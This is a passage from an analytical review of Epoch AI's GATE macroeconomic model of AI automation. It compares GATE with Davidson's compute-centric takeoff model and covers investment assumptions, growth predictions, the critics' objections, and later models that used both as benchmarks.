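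In the FTM, AI does some of the research itself, which helps shorten takeoff. If AI could do a researcher's job at a hundredth of the cost, a given budget would buy much more research in the FTM but would produce the same progress as before in GATE.

Epoch defends a dollar measure as "flexible enough" to cover automated research. A low *λ* can represent research that depends on scarce human experts. Epoch argues that as AI takes over the work, total spending becomes a better measure of research input than the number of researchers.

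But GATE keeps *λ* constant throughout the simulation. Its value is low partly because extra money bids up the pay of scarce researchers. AI researchers would ease that scarcity, so *λ* should rise as automation proceeds, towards 0.4, its value before Epoch adjusted for prices. At 0.4, a tenfold budget would make progress 2.5 times as fast. Users can choose a higher *λ*, but it then applies from 2025, before AI in the model can do the research.

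Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually imagine it, with AI rapidly improving its own algorithms while the rest of the economy changes little. In GATE, they write, algorithmic gains of several orders of magnitude in one year would require the whole economy to grow by about 1,000% a year or more. Under the model's research equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would have to more than triple for algorithms to become even ten times as efficient in a year. That would take about 5,000 times the initial software research budget of $5 billion, or roughly $25 trillion a year, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

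Greenblatt considered assumptions of this kind "fatal", because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The review asked how GATE represents AI becoming more effective at research as training runs grow, and whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories. GATE includes neither effect. Its adjustment costs follow the same formula however capable AI becomes. Once AI can do every human task, the planner stops training, because a larger run has no further use in the model.

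Greenblatt also noted that GATE divides compute between training and running AI but sets none aside for experiments, which Greenblatt believed used more compute than training. The FTM accounts for experiments. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so the paper may already cover some of Greenblatt's questions. For instance, Greenblatt was unsure whether GATE models how software progress slows near its ceiling, and it does. But the central criticism is correct, so GATE is a weaker tool than the FTM for studying how fast AI might improve itself. Greenblatt had trouble seeing what GATE added to Davidson's model.

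### Investing before AI pays off

The main objection to the planner is that it invests unrealistically early. In the default simulation, it spends heavily on AI in 2025, although AI cannot take on any new tasks until training runs are several orders of magnitude larger. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and that AI would capture much of that value after full automation. A planner that is certain full automation will come therefore has a very large incentive to bring it forward.

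Real investors are uncertain and cannot expect to collect all the benefits. Epoch called the resulting level of investment unrealistic in its announcement of *GATE*, and it offers two optional settings that make the planner more cautious. Davidson's "wake-up" rule has the opposite weakness, because rapid expansion never starts early, however clear AI's prospects are.

#### Uncertain beliefs

The first setting makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. Users list several possible limits and give each a probability, and the planner maximises expected welfare. If AI might never automate more than half of all tasks, chips built for full automation are a riskier investment.

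The planner learns as automation proceeds. In an example from Epoch AI, it begins with a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway point, the planner rules out the first possibility. The documentation splits its 50 percentage points equally between the other two, giving 55% and 45%. The formula in *GATE* instead scales up the two remaining probabilities in proportion, to 60% and 40%, which is the correct way to update them.

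This uncertainty is narrow. The planner still knows exactly how much compute each level of automation takes, provided that level is possible. It learns nothing until AI passes the lowest limit on the list, and by then the planner has already made the early investments that critics find implausible. In the simulation, the most optimistic possibility on the list is also always the true one.

#### The research wedge

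The second setting accounts for companies capturing only part of the value of their research, because competitors and customers benefit too. It divides research spending by a number *ξ*, the "research wedge" (8 by default), when the planner estimates what that spending will achieve. According to the paper, the planner makes its whole plan with this underestimate and never revises it, while the simulated economy responds to the true returns. The documentation, however, describes the wedge as lowering the actual benefits of research as well.

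The paper's formula for the wedge also mistakenly omits a factor of 1/*ξ*. As written, it makes the perceived effect of an extra research dollar proportional to (*I*/*ξ*)^(*λ* − 1), where *I* is research spending. Since *λ* is below 1, a larger wedge would make research look *more* rewarding. With the missing factor restored, a wedge of 8 multiplies the perceived return by 8^(−0.14), a reduction of only about 25%. The wedge does not affect spending on chips.

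These reasons may explain why Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone barely changed investment in 2025. When they combined a wedge of 10 with a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, first-year AI investment fell from 24% of gross world product to about 15%, still far above the real level.

Golub wanted Epoch to go further and study how taxes and subsidies on investment would change the results. Golub also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. Companies ignore some of the harm it might cause, such as political instability, as well as some of the benefits, and a race for monopoly profits could lead them to overinvest.

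Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons for the remaining gap, including fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and people's tendency to assume that things will stay normal. They see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but concede that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The possibility that GATE is wrong deserves at least as much weight, because even the cautious version of the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation would take, which no real investor knows.

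## How the predictions differ, and what later forecasters used

GATE's transition starts much earlier than the FTM's and involves far more investment. In the default simulation, the planner immediately invests at least a fifth of world output in AI, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch does not expect either outcome. According to its documentation, the results depend on the model's assumptions and are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts".

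| | FTM (2023) | GATE, default settings (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 2043 (median), cognitive tasks only | Enough effective compute for most tasks within two decades |
| Length of transition | About 3 years, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Roughly a decade of faster growth |
| AI spending | Computation grows 22% a year after the "wake-up", up to 10% of GWP | 20% to 24% of GWP in the first year |
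| World economy | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year | Growth of 6% to 60% a year during automation |

The growth range in the last row is based on Epoch's figure of "2-20 times" the recent average, which is about 3% a year. Epoch gives first-year spending as nearly $20 trillion in its announcement of *GATE* and as $25 trillion in the newsletter by Potlogea and Ho. Spending on computing capacity alone may exceed 10% of GWP, about 50 times its level when Epoch released the model. Some of that money would otherwise be invested in ordinary capital.

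### Where the differences come from

Davidson's three years cover the growth of AI's abilities, whereas Epoch's decade is a period of faster economic growth. Davidson's figures are also medians from many simulations, while the 23% comes from a single run with one value for each input.

The models' spending predictions differ because the models are built differently. If spending on computation started at $200 billion, Epoch's estimate for 2024, and grew at Davidson's 22% a year while the world economy grew at 3%, it would take more than 20 years to reach 10% of GWP. GATE's planner can pass that level in the first year because it knows what full automation will be worth.

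The models also differ at the end of the transition. In the FTM, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so progress is fastest near the end. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In GATE, AI doesn't do this research, and the planner stops training once AI can do every human task.

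The predictions also differ because the models use different parameters. GATE has a wider FLOP gap, so AI starts taking over tasks long before it can do all of them, and the economic gains come earlier. GATE also has a lower limit on software progress, 4 orders of magnitude compared with Davidson's 12, which slows the later stages.

The early growth follows largely from GATE's production function. Potlogea and Ho report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. If digital workers are plentiful and the capital stock is fixed, raising the automated share from 10% to 30% increases output by about half, or 23% a year over two years. The exact match with Epoch's figure is partly luck, since capital also changes in the simulation. If displaced workers could not move to other tasks, the same increase in automation would raise output by about 13% a year.

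### The June 2025 follow-up

Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure "extremely unlikely" to be correct. They still concluded from the simulations that AI can speed up growth more easily than they had thought, and that much larger investments in AI could be justified. By default, growth passes 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

They then made the model more cautious by applying the research wedge and uncertain beliefs from their investment test together with a rule that displaced workers cannot change tasks. When AI had automated 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive around full automation.

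The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because all three changes keep the assumption that AI eventually does everything, which nearly guarantees very fast growth near full automation. The 12% figure is more informative because human work still limits output at that stage, but the figure depends on the same uncertain automation function.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be optimistic about AI's effect on growth but only moderately confident. They think it is a mistake to give less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance that 30% growth is possible this century. They left the cautious settings off by default partly because adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would force the model towards a desired answer. That concern is fair, but leaving out known bottlenecks also biases the answer.

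### Critics who think GATE predicts too much

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE soon after its release in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds.

Benzell tried to work out how to reach that figure. Even if AGI arrived immediately, it could at first take over only work that needs no new physical equipment, perhaps a quarter of the total. Firms would have to automate all of that work within two years, which is too soon for the extra output to pay for much new capital. Average growth above 20% would also have to include people who mine by hand or clean houses. Benzell accepted that an intelligence explosion might happen within a few years, but doubted that it could show up in GDP so quickly.

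The pair also found that they could not avoid a takeoff in the interactive model. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings allowed, growth still reached 10% in 2030. This is probably partly because the FLOP gap widens as the training requirement rises. Raising the requirement for full automation by 4.5 orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶·⁵ to the maximum of 10⁴¹ FLOP, raises the compute needed for the first gains from automation by only about 2 orders of magnitude, from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10³²·⁶ FLOP.

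Fradkin instead cut the gap fraction from 55% to 40%. With the training requirement unchanged, automation then starts at about 10³²·² FLOP, roughly 40 times the default. The surge in growth came only a year later, in 2028. Fradkin found it suspicious that a parameter whose value nobody knows could shift the results. The delay is also strikingly small, because GATE's planner can multiply effective compute so quickly that large increases in the threshold delay the surge only slightly.

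Several of their other objections concern the planner, which never trains the same model twice, whereas competing companies duplicate much of each other's work. Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five to account for five leading laboratories. On the sloping part of GATE's automation function, that would lower the share of tasks AI could do by about 11 percentage points, which would delay the predicted automation but not refute the prediction.

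The objection about saving is harder to answer. Automation in GATE moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. A single representative household cannot capture that change. Benzell wanted users to set the saving rate themselves, and said he had told Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu so a year earlier.

Benzell also asked for a way to represent government choices, such as occupational licensing and safety checks that slow development. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that the model leaves out rules that could keep AI from doing the work of lawyers or judges. Users can cap training runs or tax hardware in the model, but these settings affect how fast AI develops, not whether a hospital or court may use it. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in the first few years, when AI can do a task but law, custom or mistrust keeps people doing it.

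GATE also has only one consumer good. AI might make software very cheap while barely changing the cost of housing or live concerts. If people want some of each, they spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains expensive, and overall growth depends more and more on the slowest sectors. GATE includes this effect among production tasks but not among consumer products, though Epoch lists the latter as a possible addition.

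### Critics who think it predicts too little

Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers instead find GATE far too conservative because it excludes rapid self-improvement in software. GATE also leaves out new technology outside AI, an omission that Benzell and Fradkin also criticized despite their doubts about 2027. In their example, AI that manages a warehouse's heating and cooling would make existing capital more productive, but GATE counts only the replacement of workers.

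This matters most late in the simulation. In models that rely only on accumulating capital and labour, growth often levels off after full automation, and the GATE paper proposes testing whether this still happens when AI can also make discoveries. Epoch warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation, since AI may by then do valuable work that no human can.

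Both groups of critics can be right. GATE may overestimate growth in 2027, when permits, factories and habits are the main constraints, and underestimate it after full automation, when new inventions might matter most.

### The record so far

GATE's investment path has already proved wrong. With default settings, the model's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest announced that year, committed $500 billion, or 2% of that amount. Epoch writes in its documentation that it expects such mismatches near the start, because the planner chooses the best level of investment instead of following current levels.

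The surge in growth is predicted for 2027, so it can't be tested yet, but there was little sign of it in 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described AI's economic effects in February as muted, even though models had matched industry experts on a test of realistic work tasks. In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, called the effects on the labour market relatively muted despite rapid growth in AI use. They pointed out that AI's impact could stay modest, but that the same evidence would also fit a much larger change that has only just begun.

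Trends in computation are a better test of the FTM. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold each year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. With Epoch's cautious assumption about algorithmic progress added, effective compute grows by 0.8 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. In Davidson's hand calculation, the rate was 0.7 just after the wake-up and 0.4 later. Developers have therefore been scaling up faster than Davidson's rules allow, while spending far less than GATE's planner would choose.

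The same trend can be combined with GATE's automation function, without the planner, to predict when AI could automate 30% of tasks. With maximum use of runtime compute, that would take a training run of about 10²⁹·⁴ FLOP, which is 5,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. At current rates, training runs would reach that size in about 2029. Growth would probably be well below 23%, because the world would have far fewer chips for running digital workers. But if AI in 2029 can do much less than 30% of the world's work, including physical tasks, then the automation function is wrong, not just the planner's spending.

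### Epoch's unfinished work on GATE

When Epoch released GATE, it promised a technical paper on the model's predictions "in the near future", but no such paper appears to have followed. The June 2025 newsletter is the closest substitute, and the documentation still lists a sensitivity analysis as planned. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that Epoch knows of, but lists as further work fitting it to real data and adjusting it to produce realistic predictions.

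GATE's interactive version was still online in February 2026, when an Epoch researcher asked the coding tool Claude Code to reproduce it. The copy worked as a website but predicted much less growth than the original. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of matching the original by the end of the year, partly because GATE has more than forty parameters and its solution method is unstable. Epoch AI's documentation used to explain how to use the interactive "playground". The current version leaves out those instructions but still credits the people who built the tool.

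### Later models

The clearest later use of both models is in the paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute. The paper sets out three scenarios for 2026 to 2030, without assigning them probabilities, and lists Davidson's model and GATE among the benchmarks for the extreme one. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing at 15% a year, while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

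The Anthropic model uses GATE as a benchmark, not as a component. Its users choose how quickly AI improves and spreads, so it needs no training requirement or FLOP gap. It treats chips like any other capital and leaves out decisions about saving, the part of GATE that Epoch had added to Davidson's approach. It adds wages and unemployment, which GATE cannot predict.

All three models treat tasks as complements. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and displaced workers moved to the rest, output would be 4 times as high under the Anthropic paper's setting, 5.8 times under GATE's and 8 times under the FTM's, ignoring capital. But Korinek and colleagues took their setting from research on labour markets, so the similarity isn't evidence of Davidson's influence.

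They also dropped most of Davidson's research feedback. AI adds to research in their model, but physical tasks limit research progress, and the effect on labour productivity by 2030 is well under 1%, which they describe as probably a lower bound. They write that their model cannot produce the "explosive research-driven acceleration" in a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. Anton Korinek worked on both papers.

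Davidson has continued to study that feedback. In 2025 he and Eth published *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* through the research organisation Forethought. The paper focuses on the FTM loop in which AI improves the algorithms that run it, which is the loop GATE represents least well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites both the Forethought paper and GATE, which suggests that readers interested in AI progress use them together.

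Korinek and Suh's 2024 scenarios resemble GATE in some ways, but the evidence that they were based on Davidson's model is weaker. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses their baseline, in which full automation takes 20 years and wages rise slightly before collapsing. Korinek and colleagues list these scenarios and Davidson's model as separate work on AGI and growth. Korinek commented on Davidson's draft, according to the acknowledgements in the *Takeoff speeds report*, and later on GATE. These comments show contact between the projects, but they don't show that Korinek and Suh borrowed the FLOP gap or anything else.

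The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has closer personal ties to Davidson's work. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote most of the section describing the framework in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, and another, Eli Lifland, gave feedback on the full report. In Epoch AI's impact report, Lifland says the group used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a new model of timelines and takeoff. Lifland does not name the FTM or GATE as an input there.

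Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE does not model how technology spreads through the economy, but some readers have misunderstood this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, describes GATE as combining forecasts of AI capabilities with estimates of deployment timelines. Anyone who used GATE's dates for workforce planning would be assuming that employers adopt AI as soon as it is worth running.

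### Davidson's sources

Much of what later models share with the FTM predates it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says that Davidson's model joins Cotra's framework to earlier economic models of automation, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Economists had been modelling automation task by task since a 1998 paper by Zeira, and semi-endogenous growth goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic paper, so its account of research comes directly from that tradition.

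Davidson also thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Davidson did not name those ideas in the acknowledgement, so it is impossible to divide the credit precisely. Davidson's documented contribution was to turn the ideas into a working simulation, with estimates for the FLOP gap and the returns to research, and to use it to estimate how long the transition from partial to full automation would take. Of the later models discussed here, only GATE clearly reuses the FLOP gap.
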